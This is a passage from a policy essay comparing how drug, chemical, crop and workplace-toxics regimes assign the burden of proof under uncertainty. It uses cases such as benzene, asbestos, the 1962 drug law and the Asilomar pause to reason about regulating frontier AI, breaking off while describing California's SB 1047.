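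Since a genetically modified crop can't enter the market without a decision, officials can block it by not deciding. The EU approved no new modified crops between late 1998 and 2004. *And You Thought Tariff Based Trade Barriers Were a Curse*, an article by the American law firm Keller & Heckman, describes reports that the United States was about to complain to the World Trade Organization (WTO) about this moratorium. It did complain, and in 2006 a WTO panel found that the EU had caused undue delay. Since 2015, national governments in the EU have also been able to ban the growing of an approved crop for reasons such as farm policy, without showing that it is dangerous.

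Once the EU has approved a crop, a government that wants an emergency ban on safety grounds has to produce evidence. Italy banned cultivation of an approved insect-resistant maize. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a country could take such emergency measures only if the product was evidently likely to pose a serious risk, and that the precautionary principle alone did not justify them.

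### Workplace poisons after the benzene ruling

In the benzene case, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) tried to create a restrictive default on its own authority. If a substance caused cancer, the agency presumed that no level was safe unless someone clearly proved otherwise, and set the limit at the lowest level industry could feasibly meet. In 1978 it cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1.

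Studies had linked benzene to leukaemia, but at exposures much higher than 10 parts per million, such as those of Turkish shoemakers who breathed 150 to 650 parts per million. A study of two Ohio factories had found at least five times the expected number of leukaemia cases. The report OSHA received wrongly suggested that exposure there had generally been below 15 parts per million, when it had at times reached the hundreds. OSHA's policy, however, did not require evidence of leukaemia at 10 parts per million.

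In *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down OSHA's new limit. Three justices held that OSHA had to show, with substantial evidence, that long-term exposure to 10 parts per million was "at least more likely than not" to present a significant risk. ("Substantial evidence" is a looser standard here than in drug law and does not require controlled trials.) A fourth justice agreed that OSHA had to find a significant risk but did not accept that it had made no attempt to carry its burden, and a fifth voted against the limit on other grounds. The four dissenters objected that nothing in the statute supported the "more likely than not" test.

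The three justices said that the requirement was not a "mathematical straitjacket" and that the agency had no duty to calculate the exact probability of harm. For example, they said a 1 in a billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water was plainly not significant, but a reasonable person might well consider a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying from regularly inhaling petrol vapour significant.

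Industry witnesses had testified that existing benzene exposure would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year career, that is at most 15 deaths, or 1 in 2,000 workers, which is half the 1 in 1,000 risk that the justices gave as an example of one that might be significant. OSHA had rejected the estimate, partly because it thought the exposure data were too poor. It might have met its burden with the industry's figure if it had been willing to use an uncertain estimate. In 1987 it adopted the limit of 1 part per million again, this time with numerical estimates of the risk.

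In 1981, the Supreme Court ruled in a case about cotton dust that OSHA did not also have to weigh costs against benefits (Environmental Law Reporter, 1981). OSHA still had to find a significant risk, a requirement that can prevent it from getting the evidence it needs. In a filing on cottonseed mills, the U.S. Department of Justice says all the medical experts recommended medical surveillance of the workers, partly to assess the risk accurately. In 1985, OSHA decided there was not enough evidence of a significant risk that lower exposure limits could substantially reduce.

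The table sets out the regimes step by step, with the American chemicals law before and after its reform.

| Regime | What triggers a review | Who produces the evidence | How much is enough | If nobody proves anything | How a decision reopens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US drugs since 1962 | A plan to sell a new drug, or an old one for a new purpose | The company | Controlled trials for efficacy, adequate tests for safety | The drug stays off the market | The FDA withdraws approval if the drug proves unsafe or lacks proof of efficacy |
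| US chemicals, 1976–2016 | Notice of a new chemical, or the EPA's own initiative | Mostly the EPA | Unreasonable risk, with the least burdensome remedy | The company may sell the chemical | A new rule, with the burden on the EPA |
| US chemicals since 2016 | Notice of a new chemical, or the EPA's priority list | The company, if the EPA orders tests | New chemicals: the EPA finds unreasonable risk unlikely. Old ones: it finds unreasonable risk | New chemicals wait or face restrictions. Old ones stay on sale | A new evaluation, or notice of a significant new use |
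| EU chemicals (REACH) | Making or importing a tonne a year | The company | A complete dossier. For listed substances, adequate control, or benefits that outweigh the risk and no alternative | Without a dossier, no sale. With one, sale continues. Listed substances need permission | Updated dossiers, official requests for tests, review dates |
| EU modified crops | Use of genetic modification | The company | No adverse effects, followed by a political decision | The crop stays off the market | Expiry after ten years, or suspension on new evidence |
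| US workplace toxics since 1980 | OSHA's proposal for a new limit | OSHA | A significant risk is more likely than not | The old limit stays, if there is one | A new rule, with the burden on OSHA |

### How the European Union limited precaution

The OECD says that, to be useful in rule-making, a precautionary principle must indicate what the default should be when possible harm is significant but unconfirmed. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) sets out what officials must do before they invoke the principle and which conditions their measures must meet afterwards, but it does not choose a general default.

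Officials must first identify a potentially dangerous effect and obtain as complete a scientific evaluation as possible. The precautionary principle applies if the evaluation can't determine the risk with sufficient certainty. Governments should then compare the costs and benefits of their own action and inaction, which is also the sense of inaction in the Rio Declaration. They should treat comparable cases alike and not aim for zero risk. A total ban may be disproportionate in some cases and the only possible response in others. Officials may also fund research, issue a warning or decide to do nothing.

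The Commission treats precautionary measures as provisional, but it ties their end to the state of the science instead of a date, so a pause does not expire before a five-year study ends. However, a government could keep a measure forever by not funding the research. The Commission partly anticipates this for food safety and animal and plant health, where trade rules require a country with a provisional measure to seek the missing information and review the measure within a reasonable time. The Commission says governments should not use tight budgets or political priorities to excuse excessive delay.

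The Commission notes that lawmakers already require approval before sale for drugs, pesticides and food additives, and so treat these products as hazardous until the company shows otherwise. For all other products, consumers or public authorities may have to demonstrate the danger. A precautionary measure can shift that burden to the producer, but the Commission says this must be decided case by case and cannot become a general rule. Its position is therefore milder than the Wingspread statement's.

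The EU's courts tested these conditions in a case about virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers put in animal feed to promote growth. Doctors used related antibiotics to treat people, and scientists feared that resistant bacteria would spread from animals to humans. Denmark banned the additive, but in July 1998 the EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition said that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health there and that the Danish data did not justify a ban. Denmark then submitted a new study on live rats as evidence that resistance could transfer, but the committee said it added nothing new. In December the Council, which represents the national governments, banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics in feed anyway. Pfizer Animal Health, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, sued.

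The Court of First Instance upheld the ban in 2002 but set a minimum standard of evidence. Olivier Segnana's *The Precautionary Principle* (2002), a legal commentary on the judgment, quotes its rule that a preventive measure cannot rest on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture". The Council did not have to prove conclusively that the risk was real or how serious it was, but it did need a scientific assessment by independent experts, as thorough as the circumstances allowed and based on the best available data and latest international research. The assessment had to contain enough scientific indications to conclude that the additive posed a risk.

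The court accepted that the Council had met this test with several scientific studies, and the judgment cites three of them on the link between the additive and resistance in people. A government may depart from its scientific committee's advice if it gives reasons "of a scientific level at least commensurate" with that advice. For bacitracin zinc, another of the banned antibiotics, the Council had no committee opinion. According to Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), which reprints the court's press release, the court let the Council rely on what scientists knew about other antibiotics of the same class.

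Pfizer argued that doctors in Denmark had treated the relevant infections successfully without the antibiotics threatened by resistance. The court replied that resistance is virtually irreversible and that the EU could protect drugs even if doctors still rarely used them. This is an option-value argument, because the ban kept a medicine available in case people needed it later.

A rule against conjecture can still allow very weak evidence, depending on what counts as conjecture. In 1999, the president of the court refused to suspend the ban while the case continued. According to a European Court of Justice press release, he reasoned that a transfer of resistance could not "be ruled out" and would have very serious consequences. Almost nothing can be ruled out, so this would be a poor test for a final decision, and the 2002 judgment required stronger evidence. For the AI regulator, the letter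 that says anything could happen would fail the 2002 test, but the letter about the reservoir would probably pass if independent experts confirmed that the instructions work.

OSHA knew that benzene causes leukaemia but could not say how much leukaemia a low dose causes. That gap in the evidence helped to defeat its benzene limit in the US Supreme Court. European judges would probably have upheld the limit. The European Commission says that the lack of a quantifiable relationship between dose and response should not justify inaction. Under American drug law, the same gap could keep a medicine off the market.

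### How the regimes treat the two uncertainties

All five regimes deal with missing knowledge mainly by requiring tests, and they differ in who must run them and when. Drug companies test on animals and then on people before approval. Applicants for modified crops compare each crop with its conventional relative and often feed it to rats. REACH requires more tests for substances produced in larger amounts, on the assumption that more people will encounter them. That is a sensible use of a limited testing budget, but a very toxic chemical made in small quantities may get little scrutiny. American chemicals law improved considerably in 2016, because the EPA no longer has to find evidence of danger before ordering a test.

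Regulators can also gather evidence while people work. The U.S. Supreme Court justices who imposed the burden on OSHA pointed out that it could set a limit of, for example, 5 parts per million and still require medical checks for workers exposed to less. If the checks found illness, OSHA would have evidence for a lower limit. Because this approach requires some exposure, it suits hazards whose effects doctors can detect early and reverse.

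The regimes mostly avoid path uncertainty by reviewing specific products and uses rather than a technology's long-term effects on society. The FDA asks a drug company to show that one tablet, at a stated dose, helps patients with a stated condition. If the company changes the formula or wants to market the drug for another disease, it has to submit new evidence. An EU authorization for a modified crop lasts ten years, covers specified uses and requires monitoring. American chemicals law allows the EPA to list "significant new uses" of a chemical, and a company must notify the agency before it starts one. The future of pharmaceuticals and plant breeding remains uncertain, but regulators can leave most of that uncertainty aside because companies must submit each new product to them before it reaches the public.

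OSHA regulates benzene by limiting exposure instead of listing uses. Its limit of 1 part per million in workplace air therefore applies to any process that releases benzene, including processes nobody had thought of when OSHA set it. The limit doesn't cover a new, unlisted solvent, so this method helps when future uses are unknown but the hazard is familiar.

### Where approval for a stated use breaks down

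Approving a technology for a stated use works less well when people can put it to other uses after approval. American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for a purpose the FDA has never reviewed, a practice called off-label use. This often helps patients with rare diseases, for whom no company would pay for a trial. But it also reopens the question of whether the drug is safe and effective, because the trials tested it on other patients, at other doses or for a shorter time.

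In the 1990s, doctors prescribed two appetite suppressants, fenfluramine and phentermine, together to millions of Americans, often for long periods. The FDA had approved each drug for short-term use but had never approved the combination. In 1997, after doctors reported damaged heart valves in patients, the manufacturer withdrew fenfluramine. The approval system had worked as designed for each drug, but it did not cover their combined use.

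Regulators can't test every combination of chemicals. A thousand chemicals make 499,500 possible pairs and about 166 million possible groups of three. The EU can require a separate application when breeders combine modified traits in one plant, because a company deliberately makes that combination and wants to sell it. But no company applies to create the mixture of chemicals in a river. Lawyers raised a similar problem about pesticides in Case C-616/17, the subject of *Fact or Fiction*. In 2019 the Court of Justice found the EU's authorisation rules compatible with the precautionary principle, partly because they require authorities to consider the combined effects of a product's ingredients. That requirement doesn't cover the other products a farmer sprays.

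The method fails almost completely for a technology without a fixed use. Suppose the regulator authorises an AI model for drafting letters and translating documents. The same model can write malware, and she has no practical way to stop users from asking it to. If she requires a separate approval for each purpose, she will face thousands of applications for one product, most of them from people who have already started using it. The developer may also change the model every few weeks, while a pill stays the same from year to year.

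In 2022, Congress took a modest step toward regulating products that change after approval by letting the FDA approve plans for future changes to medical devices. A company can describe how it expects to modify its software and how it will test each change, and modifications within the plan then don't need a new approval. An approval can therefore cover some uncertainty about how a product will change, but only if the company can roughly predict the changes and the device has a definite medical purpose. For a general-purpose model, a regulator could borrow OSHA's approach and restrict a dangerous ability whatever the use, as some newer AI rules do by attaching duties to the model itself. But she would need to know which abilities are dangerous and how to measure them, and an ability to cause harm is harder to measure than benzene in air.

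### Should whoever creates the uncertainty bear the burden?

Many defenders of precaution think that whoever creates an uncertain hazard should have to resolve the uncertainty. The company that makes a product knows what is in it, can often test it most cheaply, and has the most to gain from selling it. If the public has to prove the danger, the company may prefer not to find out whether its product is dangerous.

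Suppose a safety test costs $1 million and has a 10 percent chance of revealing a hazard that would end sales worth $50 million. Under a permissive default, a company that cares only about profit won't test, because testing would cost it $1 million plus an average of $5 million in lost sales. Under a restrictive default that requires the test, the same company will test, because it earns an average of $44 million with the test and nothing without it. Liability can give the same incentive under a permissive default, but only if the company expects to pay more than $60 million when an untested product turns out to be hazardous. Victims who can't trace their illness to the product will not recover nearly that much.

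American courts, however, normally put the burden of proof on whoever proposes an order or regulation, not on "whoever creates the uncertainty." The three justices applied this rule in the benzene case. Employers had exposed their workers to benzene, but OSHA had to supply the proof because it wanted to change the limit. The justices added that Congress had shifted the burden to industry for some toxic substances and could have done so here.

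Placing the burden of proof on whoever wants change protects products already on the market. The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 protected 62,000 existing chemicals this way, so a company with a safer substitute could face a review that the older, more dangerous chemical had avoided. If the burden instead applies wherever risks are uncertain, existing chemicals need safety evidence too, as under the EU's REACH regulation.

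Industry usually objects that nobody can prove a negative. Hathcock, a vice president of a trade group for supplement makers, argues in *The Precautionary Principle* (2000) that demanding "proof of safety" for new foods is an impossible requirement. He has a commercial interest, but the statistics partly support him. If 3,000 people take a drug and none suffers a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. Lowering that limit to 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 people with no cases, and no trial can lower it to zero. OSHA's cancer policy required employers to prove that a safe level of benzene existed, which Supreme Court justices also regarded as impossible.

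A law can put the burden of proof on a company without demanding zero risk. American drug law requires adequate tests by reasonably applicable methods, which a company can complete, and the EU's REACH regulation lists the data required for each tonnage band. The objection that safety can never be proved therefore applies only when nobody has said what would count as proof. However, a finite list of tests covers only the harms that officials thought of. In the 1960s, no such list would have included damage to the ozone layer.

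Large firms can also bear the cost more easily. Spread over one year's sales, a $200,000 dossier would cost $200 a tonne for a company that sells 1,000 tonnes of a chemical and $20,000 a tonne for one that sells 10. The burden may drive small firms out and leave the market to the companies with the most influence over the regulator. REACH reduces the problem with lighter requirements for small quantities, lower fees for small companies and joint registrations, in which several firms share data. These measures help when the substance and the required tests are known, but they would do less for a small AI developer that had to investigate hazards nobody had yet defined.

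Letting the company design the tests is also risky. Stirling argues that established interests are the most likely to capture regulation by framing the question their own way. A manufacturer might choose a test that is too short to reveal slow damage, then report truthfully that it found none. In the pesticides case, the Court of Justice accepted that applicants may supply their own studies, but said authorities must use the most reliable scientific data and must not always give the applicant's studies the most weight. To do this, officials need enough expertise to find flaws in those studies. A regulator could instead make the company pay for tests that an independent laboratory designs and runs. The company would still have an incentive to resolve the question, but much less opportunity to bias the answer.

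All these arguments are easier to apply to missing knowledge than to path uncertainty. AI models two generations from now will depend on the choices of many parties. A developer can reasonably answer only for its own plans, and it would be odd to make it prove what all the others will do.

Requiring a company to produce evidence is also easier to defend than always ruling against it when the evidence is inconclusive. The regulator can require an AI developer to run and disclose a set of tests whether she would allow or prohibit the technology by default. If the tests leave her in doubt, her decision should depend on how bad a mistake would be and whether she could correct it. She can't infer either from the fact that the developer created the uncertainty.

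## What mistaken restriction and mistaken permission have cost

For more than a century, governments have mistakenly permitted harmful things and mistakenly restricted harmless or useful ones. Regulators can therefore examine the losses each kind of mistake has caused.

The victims of a mistaken permission are usually easier to find than those of a mistaken restriction. *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (Seidman, 1977) describes how American doctors gave thalidomide to about 20,000 patients as an experimental drug before the FDA had approved it. Ten deformed babies were born to women who got the drug from these doctors and took it early in pregnancy. Newspapers could print photographs of the children, and parents could testify. If a heart drug that would save a thousand people a year reaches the market two years late, two thousand people die whom it would have saved, but their families will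 correctly attribute the deaths to heart disease.

An FDA commissioner in the 1970s said that his agency could not find one congressional hearing in its history about a failure to approve a drug, while hearings that criticised approvals were too frequent to count. An official who delays approval is therefore fairly safe from blame. The Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) applies this point to AI, arguing that the "unseen costs" of forgone innovation make precaution a bad general default.

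But a mistaken permission can have unseen victims too. Seidman notes that people will spend almost anything to rescue a trapped miner and much less on mine safety, where nobody yet knows whom the money will save. When a disease takes decades to appear, its future victims are as anonymous as patients who go without a drug because of a mistaken restriction.

### Asbestos

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) collects cases in which governments had warnings of harm and did not act on them. Gee and Greenberg's chapter, *Asbestos*, starts in 1898, when the British factory inspector Lucy Deane reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers' lungs. A year later a London doctor saw a sick 33-year-old man who said he was the only survivor of ten people in his workroom, but nobody checked his claim. Government inquiries in 1912 and 1917 found too little evidence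 for further action, although by 1918 insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

Britain finally commissioned a proper study, which reported in 1930 on 363 workers. A quarter had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, as did 66 percent of those with twenty years or more in the job. These were probably underestimates, since the investigators examined only current workers and missed those who had left because they were ill. The government introduced dust controls in 1931 but brought only two prosecutions under them by 1968. The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993 and France in 1997. Britain adopted a ban in 1998, a hundred years after Deane's report.

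By then asbestos was causing about 3,000 cancer deaths a year in Britain, according to official estimates. Gee and Greenberg expected 250,000 to 400,000 deaths in the European Union over the following decades, a forecast based on exposures that had already happened.

Many of those deaths came from asbestos that companies sold after its dangers were well established. After 1930 British officials knew that asbestos destroyed lungs. A 1955 study found that long-serving workers at one factory had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer, and by 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos also caused mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. Yet European imports peaked in the mid-1970s. Governments did not need a precautionary principle to act on these dangers. The years from 1898 to 1930 are a better test of precaution, and the case for it there is good, because dust controls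 would also have prevented some of the cancers that nobody had yet connected with asbestos.

The same caveat applies to the best-known estimate of the harm caused by delay. A 1999 Dutch study calculated that banning asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared 34,000 of the 52,600 victims expected between 1969 and 2030, and saved 41 billion guilders. The study was done for Greenpeace Netherlands, which had an interest in a high estimate. It also counts from a date after experts had accepted the mesothelioma evidence, so it measures the harm from ignoring a known hazard.

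Asbestos did save some lives. It made brakes safer, and a writer in 1919 claimed that it could have prevented 95 percent of the 2,216 deaths in theatre fires during the 1870s and 1880s. An early ban would have forced people to use substitutes. Gee and Greenberg say that these existed for most uses by the 1970s, and that some American oil refineries were already using mineral wool in the 1940s, but they don't attempt a full account of costs and benefits.

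Most usefully, they explain why the evidence always seemed to come too late. Asbestos diseases take ten to forty years to appear, and factories usually became less dusty in the meantime. Defenders could always say that the patients in hospital had breathed the dustier air of the past and that current levels were safe. Nobody could refute this for another twenty years, and by then defenders could make the same argument again. Workers also pointed to healthy retired colleagues at the company's annual pensioners' party, overlooking those who had died. Deane had warned against this mistake in 1898 and said that only comparative death statistics would settle the matter.

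### New drugs after 1962

The classic study of mistaken restriction is economist Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), which examines what Americans lost because the 1962 drug law made companies prove that their drugs were effective. Before the law, companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs with a formula nobody had sold before) each year. Afterwards, the average was 16.1.

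Something else might have caused the fall, so Peltzman estimated how many drugs would have appeared without the law. He assumed that companies want a certain stock of drugs on the market, which depends on the number of prescriptions and on spending on doctors, and that each year they close part of the gap between that stock and the existing one:

new drugs in a year = k × (desired stock − existing stock)

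Fitted to data from 1948 to 1962, the model gave a k of about 0.67 and predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, so he attributed the whole drop of 25 to the law. A comparison with Britain supported his conclusion. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many from 1966 to 1971.

Peltzman next tried to value the missing drugs. If people would pay $10 for a drug that sells for $6, they gain a surplus of $4, and economists can add up these surpluses from a demand curve. If useless drugs had been selling on exaggerated claims before 1962, demand for a new drug should have fallen as doctors learned the truth. Peltzman compared demand one year and four years after launch and found that it barely fell. He estimated that consumers wasted $0.4 million on useless drugs in the first year, against benefits of $43 million. By his estimate,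 the benefits over time from one year's new drugs were worth $491 million to consumers before the law and $82 million after it, a net loss of roughly $400 million for every year the law was in force. If each drug's benefits lasted only 15 years, the loss was about $330 million.

Peltzman warned readers to treat these figures as orders of magnitude. The prediction rests on four numbers fitted to 15 annual observations, and other things changed in the early 1960s, including how nervous companies were after thalidomide. More seriously, the valuation counts a useless drug as valuable if doctors never find out that it is useless. At Senate hearings in 1973, Senator Gaylord Nelson gave the example of a drug that doctors prescribed constantly although most experts thought they should hardly ever use it. Peltzman had tried to meet this objection by checking expert lists. California's list of drugs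 that the state would pay for included 43 percent of the new drugs from 1946–62 and only 29 percent of those from 1964–70, although the FDA had vetted the later ones for effectiveness. That is evidence against a large fall in useless drugs, but a committee may also be slow to add recent products to its list.

The paper also left out safety, the issue that had persuaded Congress to act. Peltzman concluded from a separate calculation that Americans would probably be better off accepting more thalidomide-like disasters in return for faster progress. Seidman calls that analysis "highly speculative", as it had to be, because nobody knew how many disasters the law had prevented. The law may have been neither necessary nor sufficient to stop thalidomide itself. An FDA reviewer had held the drug up under the old rules, and a Cato Institute article (2024) cites drug researchers who think the new rules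 would have let it through.

The FDA told the 1973 hearings that the number of important new drugs had not fallen and that Americans lacked no valuable medicine available elsewhere. William Wardell, a pharmacologist, then compared drugs one by one and argued that Britain had gained more from its earlier access than it had lost through side effects. In 1974 the FDA's head of drugs withdrew the claim that Americans were missing nothing. The agency approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972. Staff attributed this to a single official who distrusted the companies and could block approvals, so part of the delay had little to do with the law's text.

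Even for a particular drug, it can be hard to judge whether patients were better off without it. When senators pressed Peltzman for examples of what Americans were missing, he mentioned practolol, a British heart drug that affected breathing less than the American alternative. British doctors later discovered that it could cause serious eye damage, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. An economist on a government review panel concluded that the evidence didn't support a firm judgment about the law's overall effect on consumers. That seems right, although the evidence that the law reduced the number of new drugs is considerably stronger than the evidence about what the lost drugs were worth.

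### Electricity and telephones

After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Japan shut down its nuclear reactors over the next year or so and burned more fossil fuel, which made electricity more expensive. The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that people heated their homes less as a result, and that the extra deaths this caused in cold weather outnumbered those from the accident itself.

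This study makes the unseen victims of a restriction visible, using differences in prices and deaths that no family could have noticed. But closing reactors could not prevent an accident that had already happened. The benefit of the shutdown was a lower chance of the next accident, and no death statistics can show an accident that didn't occur. To call the shutdown a mistake, someone has to estimate how likely another accident was. (The estimate also leaves out deaths from the extra air pollution, which would count against the shutdown.)

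People can also blame restrictions for decisions that companies made for other reasons. By late 1975, American utilities had deferred 122 of 191 planned nuclear plants, largely because borrowing had become expensive and demand for electricity was growing slowly. Yet critics often say that fear stopped the building of plants after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

Jerry Hausman, an economist at MIT, used demand curves much as Peltzman did to value telephone services that American regulators had delayed. In 1997 he estimated that the late arrival of voice mail and mobile phones had cost consumers billions of dollars a year. Regulators had been arguing over who should get licences and which companies could offer which services, not guarding against a physical hazard. Hausman's estimates therefore don't show how often precaution is mistaken, but they show how expensive a delay can be when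 nobody yet misses the product. Few people in the 1970s could have said what a mobile phone would be worth to them, so path uncertainty hides benefits as well as harms.

### Counting false alarms

Lists of disasters can't show which mistake is more common. All the cases in the European Environment Agency's 2001 volume were mistaken permissions. Its editors invited industry to submit examples of needless precaution but received none they considered suitable.

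Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, went looking for them. They searched the literature, interviewed experts and collected 88 alleged false alarms, most of them from a few books and articles by critics of regulation. They accepted a case only if the authorities had actually imposed a measure and later evidence gave "high confidence" that the suspected risk was absent. Four cases passed:

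- American officials urged farmers to plant extra maize in 1971 because they expected a crop disease to return.
- The United States required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin from 1977.
- The United States tried to vaccinate its whole population against swine flu in 1976.
- The FDA was reluctant to allow food irradiation, which kills germs.

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false alarms is misplaced, but their numbers don't support so strong a conclusion. In their judgment, about a third of the 88 cases they examined were real risks, and in another third the science was still unsettled. They counted the unsettled cases as not being false alarms, which puts the burden of proof on anyone who says that a restriction was unnecessary. Excluding the cases they rejected for other reasons, such as alarms that led to no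 regulation, the share of false alarms ranges from about 6 percent if all the unsettled risks are real to more than 50 percent if none is.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that even the "real" category includes too many cases. Among other things, he says, the reviewers treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and ambiguous statistical associations as known causes.

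The 88 cases are also drawn from complaints, so they leave out restrictions that nobody complained about and products that companies never developed. Mistaken restrictions tend to be harder to detect than mistaken permissions, which tend to come to light eventually because people use the product and fall ill. Once a substance is banned, scientists have less reason to study it and no users to examine. Two of the four accepted cases, maize and swine flu, were emergency programmes that held back no product.

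The swine flu case also shows that acting on a false alarm can be reasonable. In January 1976 a new flu strain infected soldiers at a base in New Jersey and killed one of them. It resembled the strain behind the 1918 pandemic. President Ford set aside $135 million for vaccines, 40 million people received one, and the epidemic never came. The programme also caused some deaths. But the 1968 flu pandemic had cost the country $3.9 billion. If vaccination would have prevented a loss of that size, the money was well spent as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 3.5 percent, and officials had good reasons to think it was. This calculation leaves out deaths from both the vaccine and the flu. Officials made a more doubtful decision when they rejected one adviser's suggestion to make the vaccine and store it until the danger was clearer. They feared that distribution would take too long.

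A later project by Wiener, Rogers and colleagues handled selection much better. They drew 100 risks at random from a list of nearly 3,000, instead of collecting famous disputes, and compared how strictly the United States and Europe had regulated each one between 1970 and 2004. They found rough parity, with a slight shift towards greater European strictness over the period. This largely confirms their earlier conclusion from selected cases. However, they measured strictness, and a stricter rule may be a wise precaution or a waste. Nobody seems to have taken a random sample of regulations and worked out how many were mistaken.

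### The pause on recombinant DNA

In 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues reported a practical way to splice foreign genes into bacteria, which then copied them. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had already postponed a related experiment that would have put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Nobody knew whether such bacteria could escape from a laboratory, survive in people or make them ill. Nor did anyone know how biologists would use the method.

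In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not naturally have. The other would join DNA from tumour viruses and other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They advised caution about splicing in other animal DNA but did not ask anyone to stop. In effect, the letter set a voluntary restrictive default for a short list of experiments and a permissive one for the rest of biology. They admitted that they had hardly any data on the danger.

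About 150 people, most of them biologists, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They recommended that most of the work resume under precautions that matched its estimated danger. These included physical precautions, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air, and biological ones, above all bacteria so weakened that they would die outside the laboratory. The participants still opposed attempting the most dangerous experiments. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, turned the recommendations into detailed guidelines. The pause lasted seven months if it ended at Asilomar, and almost two years if it ended with the guidelines.

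Scientists learned little about the hazard during those seven months, but they gained time to agree on a plan. Most of the evidence came afterwards, from work under containment. Researchers bred the weakened bacteria and found that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* survived poorly in the human gut. Government scientists put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria, exposed mice to them, and found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus. In 1977 biologists discovered that many animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria can't remove, so bacteria were less likely to make animal proteins by accident. The NIH began to relax its rules at the end of 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only ordinary laboratory precautions or were exempt.

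No epidemic followed, and the pause may have been a success. But later evidence suggests that most of these experiments were harmless, in which case no epidemic would have followed without the pause either. Much of the NIH's early rulebook would arguably meet Hansen and Tickner's definition of a false alarm. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regard the whole affair as a mistake. The better argument for the pause is that it did little harm and that the scientists could not have known the answer in 1974. On that view the pause, like the swine flu programme, was a sensible decision whatever the facts turned out to be, and it was much easier to reverse.

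Conditions also favoured the pause. The technique was new, few laboratories had mastered it, many depended on the same public funder, and companies had not yet invested much. The pause lasted months, so nobody had to hold back for long while a rival carried on. Scientists could also name the experiments that worried them. A regulator who wants to copy Asilomar for a technology with large investors and competing countries can't assume that a request in a journal would have the same effect.

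Asilomar's organisers left out biological weapons and the alteration of human genes, which were the questions about the technology's direction. The conference dealt mainly with missing knowledge about whether particular bacteria were dangerous, so it is weak evidence that a pause can settle where a technology should go.

The rules still influenced how the research developed. In the late 1970s several teams were racing to make human insulin in bacteria. One team built the gene from chemicals, a method the NIH rules did not cover, and succeeded in 1978. A Harvard team working with natural human DNA had to take its experiment to a high-security laboratory in England, where the experiment failed.

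### Hazards without a precedent

A regulator needs more than a record of past harms when a technology's worst outcome has never happened. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends that policymakers also use predictions, simulations and historical comparisons. But historical comparisons cannot include a mistake that killed everyone, because nobody would have survived to record it. A regulator who averages past mistakes will therefore give such a disaster no weight, however likely it is.

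Statistics on past technologies can't settle whether mistaken permission is far worse than mistaken restriction or its danger is negligible. If people have introduced 300 powerful technologies and none has caused a global catastrophe, the true rate of catastrophe could still be as high as about 1 in 100, by the same rule that applies to drug trials without side effects. A 1 percent chance of killing 8 billion people is an expected loss of 80 million lives, 200 times the highest forecast of asbestos deaths in the European Union. Even the limit of 1 in 100 assumes that the next technology resembles the others.

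There is more evidence about the losses from a short delay. Studies like Peltzman's and Hausman's give rough estimates of the benefits people lose each year while they wait, and a six-month delay loses about half as much. This estimate would be too low if AI's benefits, such as cures for most diseases, were as unprecedented as its feared harms. Even so, a regulator can roughly estimate the losses from a short pause more easily than those from the disaster it is meant to prevent.

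Writers who dislike precaution often make an exception for catastrophes. The Technology Liberation Front essay accepts precaution as the right default for autonomous weapons, on the ground that unrestricted use would clearly be catastrophic. But the harm from an unprecedented hazard isn't clear in advance, so the exception wouldn't apply until it was too late to help. The swine flu officials, by contrast, had the pandemics of 1918, 1957 and 1968 as precedents.

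Earlier cases suggest how officials can gather evidence while risks are uncertain. Deane's comparative death statistics would have required little more than lists of where people had worked and when they died, and by 1918 insurers had seen enough to refuse cover to asbestos workers. After Asilomar, biologists learned most from supervised work that they could stop. A regulator can require records of who uses an AI model and what goes wrong from the first day of a limited release, whether the law permits or restricts release by default. Such records would help with harms that start small or build up slowly, as asbestos disease did, but they would give no warning of a catastrophe that came without smaller accidents first.

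## Who must show what under current frontier AI rules

Several laws already require AI developers to publish safety plans, test their models or report incidents. But as of December 2026, neither American federal law, the main state laws nor the European Union's AI Act requires the developer of a frontier model to convince an official that the model is safe before releasing it. California came closest to such a rule in 2024.

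### California and New York

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety plan and make sure it could shut the model down. The bill would also have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack.

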